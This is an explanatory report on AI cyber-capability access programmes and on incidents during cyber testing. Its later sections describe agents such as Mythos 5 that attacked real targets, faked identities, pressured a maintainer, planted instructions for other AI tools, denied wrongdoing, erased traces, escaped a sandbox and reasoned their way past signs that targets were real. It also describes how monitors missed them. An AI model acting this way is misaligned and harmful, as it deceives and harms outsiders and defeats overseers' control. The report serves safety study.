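CAISI publishes much more about some Chinese models than about the American ones it tests before release. Its assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is 21 pages long, with appendices on the benchmarks, test set-up and statistical method. CAISI's findings on GPT-5.5 appear as two short passages in OpenAI's system card, with no scores. OpenAI had given CAISI a less-restricted model for those tests, so the results that depend most on special access are the hardest to check.

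Published system cards may also give a biased picture of how often findings stop a release, because developers usually publish them for models they launch. If a government test persuaded a company to abandon a model or quietly delay it, the public might never see the result. To show that a test changed a decision, a developer would need to publish its release plan from before the test, the date it received the finding, and what it then changed. None of the government tests described here comes with all three.

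## Why do some cybersecurity defenders get more permissive models early?

Developers give some defenders more permissive models so that they can find and fix software flaws before attackers have models that can find them. This reasoning depends on the assumption that attackers will eventually get such models, whatever any single developer does. In April 2026, Anthropic predicted in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that skills like those of Claude Mythos Preview would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely. By June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other AI companies to have models of that class within 6 to 12 months.

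A developer that kept its model from everyone would waste that time. The public version doesn't help defenders much either, because finding a flaw involves reading the code, spotting the mistake and checking that it matters, whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes running into the new guardrails in April, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. Helton argues that AI agents greatly speed up the work of red teams, who attack an organisation's systems with its permission to find weaknesses.

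Developers therefore check the user as well as the request. A passport or business registration can't prove good intentions, but it gives the developer a person or organisation to hold responsible. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI thinks the risk depends on the model, who is using it, what evidence there is that they can be trusted, and how much access they have.

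### How long a head start has to be

A head start protects users from a flaw only if defenders can finish the whole repair before attackers get an equally good model. Suppose the head start is *L* days, and defenders need *f* days to find the flaw, *c* days to confirm and report it, *p* days to write a patch, and *u* days to get users to install it. They finish in time if *f* + *c* + *p* + *u* < *L*.

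For example, a defender might find a flaw on day 10 and take 30 days to confirm and report it. Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes about two weeks to patch on average, so the patch is ready on day 54. If users take another 45 days to install it, the repair is complete on day 99, well within a six-month lead. But if four months pass before anyone checks the report, the repair isn't complete until day 219, more than a month after the lead ends.

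Defenders' lead could be shorter than Anthropic expects. In UK AISI's July comparison, open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. The lead also shrinks if outsiders gain access to the restricted model, as reportedly happened with Mythos. An attacker may need only one flaw, so defenders who fix 90 out of 100 make a break-in harder but still possible.

### Project Glasswing

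Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving its Mythos Preview model to 11 named partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It expected partners to search their code for flaws, test compiled programs without the source code, and try breaking into their own systems.

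Anthropic's own searches suggested that Mythos Preview could find flaws that people and older tools had missed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated tools had run the line of code containing it five million times without detecting it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. The software's maintainers have fixed all of these flaws. Anthropic chose them as illustrations, so they are evidence of what the model can do but not of how often it does it.

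The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and judged that the model had a lower false-alarm rate than human testers. With the model's help, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The better model may not explain the whole increase, because Mozilla may have searched one release more thoroughly than the other.

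On 2 June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Many provide power, water, healthcare or communications, or maintain software that other organisations rely on. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

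Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. So far, more than 33,000 have a high or critical rating. The May figure of 10,000 included only serious flaws, so comparing it with 129,000 exaggerates the growth. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because its figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners. That estimate could be too high if the partners that found the most flaws were also the most likely to respond.

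Outsiders can check the open-source findings more easily than the partners' totals. When a flaw is still too dangerous to describe, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash of the details, a kind of fingerprint. Once it releases the report, anyone can use the hash to confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed the text. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains how the company marks findings it withdraws, and notes that three totals went down in the November update.

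### How Mythos differs from Fable

When Glasswing began, its partners had a model that the public couldn't use in any form. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5, the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted, for Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the next pair in much the same way.

Defenders with Mythos 5 therefore had no head start over Fable 5's users, but they were allowed to do things that Fable 5 blocks. Their advantage over attackers now depends on whether Fable 5's safeguards keep working and how soon other developers release equally capable models. A reliable jailbreak for Fable 5 would immediately remove much of that advantage.

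The name Mythos doesn't always mean the cyber safeguards are off. Anthropic also planned to offer Mythos 5 to selected biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cyber safeguards in place.

Fable and Mythos perform about the same on most other work. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never switched to the weaker fallback model, and the company considers Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to perform effectively the same in those sessions. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened.

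Anthropic doesn't give Fable 5.2's scores on its two cyber tests, but it does include Opus 5.5, another public model, with the safeguards removed.

| Model | CyScenarioBench | CVE Rediscovery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 76.3% | 89.6% |
| Opus 5.5 without safeguards | 67.6% | 81.3% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 61.7% | 78.3% |

Without its safeguards, Opus 5.5 outscored Mythos 5.1, a model that Anthropic was offering only to vetted organisations. A defender could therefore gain a lot from fewer restrictions on a public model, even without access to the latest Mythos. For the same reason, Anthropic couldn't keep cybersecurity skills from attackers just by restricting Mythos models.

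### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, two months before Glasswing. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, and organisations that wanted more permissive models could seek a limited partnership. That spring, OpenAI announced plans to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses security work less often and can analyse compiled software for malware or flaws without the source code.

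OpenAI's plan was much broader than Anthropic's. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasts it with Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview, then limited to roughly 40 organisations. But OpenAI first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, so most verified users did not get the most permissive model straight away.

In May, OpenAI described three levels of access. The public had GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Approved defenders had fewer requests blocked by classifiers when they looked for vulnerabilities, analysed malware, checked patches or worked out how a compiled program functions. The system still blocked credential theft, malware deployment, attacks on other people's systems, and techniques for hiding in a network or staying there after a break-in. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for red teaming and penetration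 testing, which involve trying to break into a system with the owner's permission. OpenAI checked these users' identities more strictly and controlled their accounts more closely.

These levels have since become the Daybreak tiers. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defensive work such as analyzing malware and responding to attacks, while Daybreak Red is for advanced security testing. The table shows what OpenAI offered in late November 2026.

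| Model | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

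Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red. An independent researcher could therefore use GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals, but would generally face the same safeguards as the public on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI plans to extend Astra's advanced security uses through Blue, but so far only people whose organisations also have Red approval have received them. OpenAI makes exceptions to the Red rule for some individuals, but nobody can apply for one.

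Applicants have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the work they want to do. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Paying for a contract doesn't guarantee approval. After approval, the extra permissions stay off until an administrator enables them and the user turns them on for a request. Users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and some safeguards remain even with Red.

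OpenAI also limits the use of permissive models under zero data retention, which means the developer doesn't keep a customer's prompts and answers. Many companies want this when they work with confidential code, but it makes misuse harder to detect. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, it warned that permissive models might not be available with zero data retention, especially through other companies' platforms, where it has less information about the user. Daybreak approval still doesn't include zero data retention by default. A project that already has zero data retention needs an additional system, Private Safety Processing, to use GPT-6 Cyber.

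### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic began its Cyber Verification Program alongside Opus 4.7 in April. For the first six months, it offered one level of reduced safeguards, on Opus and Sonnet models only. Organisations needed a place in Glasswing to use Mythos. On 6 October, Anthropic combined the two into one programme with three tiers, all of which include the latest Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the conditions.

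| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, building exploits and attack tools | Testing critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
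| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also provide their legal name, address and registration number. The Red Team tier also requires evidence of security work. An established testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent credit for discovering a published vulnerability. A smaller firm without either can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers, and has done relevant work in the past 12 months.

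In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request with a stated malicious purpose. Approved users may still get refusals and classifier blocks on permitted work.

Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Approved customers with an existing exemption can continue without data retention for internal work. Anthropic is also developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that would store the data on a customer's infrastructure and monitor it there automatically.

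Anthropic is more open than OpenAI to individuals who want its strongest model, since an independent researcher can apply to use Mythos 5.2 in the Defense tier. The researcher still can't get permission to build exploits, because that requires the Red Team tier.

### Repairs lag behind discovery

Defenders can now find flaws much faster than they can fix them, which is the largest problem for the head-start argument. By May, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 possible flaws of all severities. The table shows what happened to the ones it rated high or critical.

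| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by outside security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 reports include some that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers, at their request, without the usual check. About 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic estimated that the scans had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, assuming the unchecked findings were as reliable as the checked ones. About 2% of that estimated total had a patch.

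Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw's details become public, and most were still early in that period. Some patches had probably come out without an announcement, so Anthropic hadn't counted them. Maintainers were also overloaded. Several told Anthropic they were short of time, and some asked it to slow down its reports. The first two problems may ease with time, but a model that is better at finding flaws makes the overload worse unless maintainers also get help with repairs.

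The speed of repair depends heavily on who owns the code. Anthropic's product Claude Security helps companies scan and fix their own software. In its first three weeks, customers used it with the public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic explains that these companies could change their own code, while open-source repairs often depend on volunteers. Mozilla could fix 271 flaws for a similar reason. A public model used by engineers who can change the code may therefore prevent more harm than a restricted model whose reports nobody has time to read.

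The backlog also creates a new risk. In May, Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws that it estimated were of high or critical severity. Anyone who stole such a list could skip much of the work of finding flaws, which the restrictions are meant to make difficult.

Axios reported that some experts think discovery counts overstate the danger, because many flaws found by AI tools aren't new or easy to exploit. The independent checks support part of this criticism. About 91% of the checked flaws were real, but only 62% were serious enough to deserve a high or critical rating. Even so, that leaves more than a thousand confirmed serious flaws in widely used software.

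Anthropic accepts that finding flaws isn't enough. When it launched its Cyber Mission programme on 8 October, Anthropic (2026) wrote of Glasswing that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The programme sends engineers to help operators of critical infrastructure and offers open-source projects free scans with suggested patches. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* had already announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. According to SecurityWeek, the fund's grants will pay for patches, repair methods that other projects can reuse, and designs that resist whole classes of attack.

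These measures address the right problem, but there is little evidence yet of their effect. Todd reported in October, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, that experts still saw repair as the main bottleneck. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* cites a joint warning from three security organisations that attackers using AI are likely to overwhelm defenders in the near term. The best measure of the head start would be how many serious flaws defenders fixed before an attacker could have found them, but the 129,000 total includes only discoveries.

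### Who benefits first

Large companies were the first to benefit from Glasswing. Its launch partners included the security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, while their smaller competitors had no access to Mythos Preview unless they were among the 40 or so other organisations that received it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models now gives companies a competitive advantage, as talent, data and infrastructure do. A security company can find more flaws for its customers with a better model, but it needs an AI developer to grant it access.

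Anthropic replies that large companies maintain software that everyone else depends on. Fixing a flaw in a common operating system protects a small hospital outside Glasswing, provided the hospital installs the update. This is a good reason to begin with the companies that own that code, but a weaker reason to favour one security vendor over another, since the advantage in selling security services goes mainly to the vendor.

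OpenAI tried to distance itself from choosing which defenders get access. Fouad Matin, one of its cyber researchers, told reporters that "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". OpenAI instead used objective criteria and identity checks that legitimate defenders of any size could pass. But it now approves organisations separately for GPT-6 Cyber and offers individuals less than businesses, so it still makes such choices, though among a larger group.

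Outsiders had little information about how Anthropic chose its partners. In June, it described the kinds of organisation it wanted but did not name the 150 new members. CyberScoop learned from sources that the security companies Netskope and Rubrik were among them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also got access. There may be good security reasons to keep the list private, since attackers could use it to choose which organisations to target for access to Mythos. But without the list, a rejected company can't tell whether Anthropic treated applicants consistently.

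The October rules are clearer because they list the evidence applicants need. Meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee a place in the Red Team tier, and Anthropic reviews applications for the Specialized tier, which has the fewest restrictions, with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move straight into the Specialized tier, while new applicants must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and that the Red Team tier isn't enough for their work. Organisations that joined early therefore get access that a similar organisation applying today might not.

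Public bodies did not always get access first either. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reportedly lacked access to Mythos when other US agencies had it. When GPT-5.4-Cyber launched, OpenAI was discussing access with US government agencies but wasn't offering it to them. Daybreak now has a separate application for governments. CISA's lack of access would be a serious gap if it had to rely on other agencies to learn about threats to the networks it protects, though less so if those agencies quickly shared what they found.

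Defenders who get access can also lose it. After the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They warned that the restrictions would weaken the country's defences. When the government lifted its controls, Anthropic said it had restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, which did little to reassure partners abroad.

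Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. Mythos Preview was to cost partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens after the free credits ran out. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40, about two-thirds less. But a small organisation still needs people who can check the results and make the repairs.

Anthropic estimated in June, when Glasswing had about 200 members, that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. One way to reach more defenders is to give them the model's findings without access to the model itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that since August, business customers have been able to use Claude Security to scan their code with Mythos 5, and that Anthropic is adding it to other companies' security products. Customers see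 the results but can't instruct the model directly. This suits a company that wants to check its own software, but a red team still needs a model it can direct.

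## What has gone wrong when safeguards were switched off for testing?

In July 2026, testers and developers found that AI models running with reduced safeguards had attacked real people and companies during cyber tests. The best-documented case happened at UK AISI, which published an account about a week after discovering it and later reproduced the behaviour in simulations. Similar incidents occurred in tests built by Irregular. Outsiders also reportedly gained access to a restricted model without Anthropic's approval.

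### The UK AISI incident

In July, UK AISI tested seven models over a total of 122 runs to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. As usual in its cyber tests, the institute switched off the developers' classifiers and allowed internet access, in this case so that agents could download tools.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took actions on the live internet that AISI hadn't authorised. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of them in one long sequence.

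Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from the institute's technical report that traces this sequence over about 34 hours. The agent searched for terms related to its task, found an unrelated open-source project, and apparently mistook it for part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. It also sent deceptive messages to real people and planted instructions meant to mislead other AI coding tools. When someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and backed up the denial with a second fake account. It then edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

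The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, which the agent could then briefly access. The institute found that no real-world harm resulted, but said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases because the outcome depended on people being careful. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute considered the incident its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

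OpenAI (2026) reports that, in a single run, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access credential that another developer's agent had left in public and registered accounts with outside services. The model also placed attack code on a server that could be reached from the public internet. The server set-up didn't work, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted it.

Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21%) included unsanctioned actions, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The other five models had none in 44 runs. These rates may exaggerate how often an agent would start such activity by itself, because the runs affected each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left.

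On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found the malicious code submission and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The monitoring covered unusual traffic in general, and the institute had no real-time monitoring of the agents' actions. If the agent had used only ordinary connections, the activity might have continued longer.

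Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after this and the Irregular incidents.

### What the test set-up contributed

The incident was possible because the institute had given the agents an open internet connection, which let them reach the outside without breaking out of their sandbox, the isolated environment in which they ran. The institute had accepted this risk with earlier models, and it admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had some warning that agents would explore beyond their task. In April, UK AISI reported that an agent in one of its own sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

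Mythos 5 attacked real targets in about a fifth of its runs, while five other models never did. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers did this. That is a fair criticism of the set-up, but it doesn't explain the difference between the models.

In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task harder and led the agent to conclude that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended limits. The institute thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more creative and less acceptable methods. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

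The instructions were also incomplete in every run. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the simulated networks to attack and named several systems as out of bounds, but it didn't prohibit deceiving people or explain how agents could and couldn't use the internet. The institute had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models that were supposed to have learned acceptable behaviour in training. A human tester would be unlikely to read the same prompt as permission to deceive strangers, so the incomplete instructions only partly excuse the model.

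### Mythos 5's own conduct

In October, UK AISI published its follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. During long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary and works from that. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another AI system simulated the responses, so nothing reached the outside world. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person.

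After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would cause harm, but it continued the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The prohibition might have worked better in the original prompt, where such instructions usually appear. These runs began with an attack already under way, so they measure how readily the model stops, not how often it would start one.

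The researchers also asked each model whether the maintainer was real and identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the answers. The most common was that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Mythos 5 cited the year 2026 as a sign of simulation, although it was released in June of that year. Every invalid argument favored the maintainer being simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

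Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model they compared, including less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. This evidence comes from the models' answers and written reasoning, which may not reveal what drove their behaviour.

#### How other models behaved

The follow-up study then tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking scenarios. Each run began with a summary of failed attempts to solve the task, and the researchers measured how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic had run a similar test in September, using tasks that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action of any kind, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system.

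| Model | UK AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Anthropic: at least one severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not tested |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not tested |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Not tested |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not tested |

Anthropic's figures are higher partly because it counted more kinds of action and its automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 has the worst score in both columns. UK AISI turned off the classifiers for all eight models, so the differences between them must have other causes.

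Some models might behave worse than their low scores suggest. When GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or scope, so a more capable model that reasoned the same way might have gone further. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that their behaviour was being tested, whereas Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. Models that suspected a test might behave worse when they don't suspect one. GPT-6 Astra's score, however, could be too high. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning stated that the responses it received were fabricated, so it might be more careful with real targets.

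#### A training decision

Anthropic has found a possible reason why Mythos 5 did so badly. It trained two versions of the model, only one of them on tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. In some of these tasks, a legitimate obstacle made success impossible, and the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure. Anthropic released the version without this training because employees found it much more usable, and the company's tests showed only slightly worse behaviour.

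Anthropic now believes this was a mistake. In a later experiment, it trained a copy of Mythos 5 from a midway point with more of these tasks. The copy averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model (lower is better). UK AISI didn't have the training data to check this explanation. Anthropic considers the explanation incomplete because it found no single root cause.

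### The Irregular incidents

UK AISI had opened the internet connection deliberately, but in Irregular's tests it was open by accident. Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs. In August, Anthropic discovered a fourth, which had happened the previous January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

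In all four incidents, the prompt said Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag. The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect public versions. In at least the first three incidents, they still had their safety training, so they weren't helpful-only models.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
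|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after trying to abort its task | Occasionally raised the possibility, but continued |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognised that the company was real, but continued |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems ran, then used a security company's credentials to enter its database | Argued that the environment was simulated, and continued |
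| Internal Anthropic research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

OpenAI had a similar problem. On 29 July, Irregular told the company that a model had attacked a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. The model found credentials for the website and used them to operate the site. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) adds that Meta's models reached outside systems through Irregular's environment, though this claim comes from an AI-generated summary.

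These incidents did more confirmed damage than the one at UK AISI, even though the models made less effort to deceive people. They also took longer to discover. UK AISI noticed the activity within three days, while Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the attacks.

Irregular attributed the matching company name to "human oversight", according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Irregular normally checks that its fictional targets don't match real companies. Mythos performed as intended in most of the thousands of tests. Irregular still argues that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and testing without it could underestimate the danger.

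#### Human error or model behaviour?

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' behaviour. The models had reason to think everything was simulated, because their instructions implied it. By September, Anthropic also blamed the models' biased reasoning and their recklessness in pursuing the task.

The strongest evidence for this change comes from the Mythos 5 incident. Early in the run, the model's reasoning included a statement that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". Anthropic later reran the model from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, but this made little difference until the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same responses from outside systems without the preceding transcript, the copies were much more likely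 to interpret them as coming from real systems.

Further tests also weakened a hopeful finding from July, that Anthropic's newest model, the internal research model, stopped once it realised its target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from the same point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time. The original result may have been luck, so it is weak evidence that newer models are more careful.

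Most of this evidence comes from the models' developer or from the institute that ran the tests. METR has agreed to investigate the Anthropic incidents independently, and UK AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR too.

### Would classifiers have prevented the attacks?

No published test shows directly that classifiers would have prevented the UK AISI incident. The follow-up study ran every model with the classifiers off, so it has no results with them on for comparison.

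The nearest evidence is Anthropic's test of its classifiers on the transcripts of the first three Irregular incidents. The classifiers used with Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 all triggered within the first 7,000 tokens. The instructions described an offensive hacking exercise and probably triggered the classifiers, so this result doesn't show that they could detect an attack on a real target. Anthropic therefore repeated the test on the models' actions alone. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, and a single flag is enough to end a session.

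This is fairly strong evidence that classifiers would have stopped the Irregular attacks. They would also have stopped the authorised exercises, because many of the flags came before the models reached the internet. Mythos 5 was doing similar work at UK AISI, so the same classifiers would probably have ended those runs early. It's less clear whether they would have flagged the messages to the maintainer, which were closer to fraud than to hacking. OpenAI hasn't reported a similar test for GPT-5.6 Sol.

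Other safeguards gave mixed results on the Irregular transcripts. A filter in Anthropic's coding product, which checks each action before the model takes it, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. A separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

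Testers have to turn off the classifiers to measure a model's full hacking ability, but they can usually cut off its internet access. Anthropic believes the Irregular incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

The same risk could affect defenders. UK AISI stressed that the configurations it tested aren't commercially available, but Anthropic's partners also use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Red teams do give that instruction, and they may do so on a network with live connections to other companies. Anthropic promises separate guidance for these partners in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

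### The Hugging Face incident

Isolation can fail too. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape from a sealed test environment. They then reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Unlike the models in the other incidents, these models had to escape before they could attack anyone.

This incident is weak evidence about the effects of removing safeguards. Anthropic's summary doesn't specify which safeguards, if any, OpenAI had reduced, and OpenAI treats the incident as separate from the two involving outside testers.

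Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack to see whether its own models would repeat it. None of the eight production models it tested did. Anthropic also deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that reward cheating, and that version attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. The result suggests that flawed training can make a model more likely to carry out such an attack, but it doesn't establish what caused the behaviour of OpenAI's models.

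### Unauthorised users, insiders and theft

People can also misuse a less-restricted model or gain access to one without permission. In the best-known case, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing two weeks earlier. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) notes that Bloomberg relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter.

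According to Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, one member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed where to find the model online using leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. Hackers had taken that information from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models. The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story, but hadn't used the model for cyberattacks.

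Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment, but it did not confirm the details of Bloomberg's account. It had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. If Bloomberg's account is right, the unauthorised users got in through a supplier, so Anthropic's checks on its partners did not keep them out.

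The contractor's reported role makes this partly an insider case, though it isn't clear whether they misused permissions they already had. The other incidents in this section began with authorised tests, and none involved a tester who deliberately turned a less-restricted model against a real target. Such misuse is possible and could be hard to detect, because cyber tests generate hacking activity by design. At UK AISI, the unsanctioned actions went unnoticed for up to three days even though no staff were trying to hide them.

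Accidental misuse by staff is easier to document because human error contributed to the Irregular incidents. Anthropic is building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than it intends.

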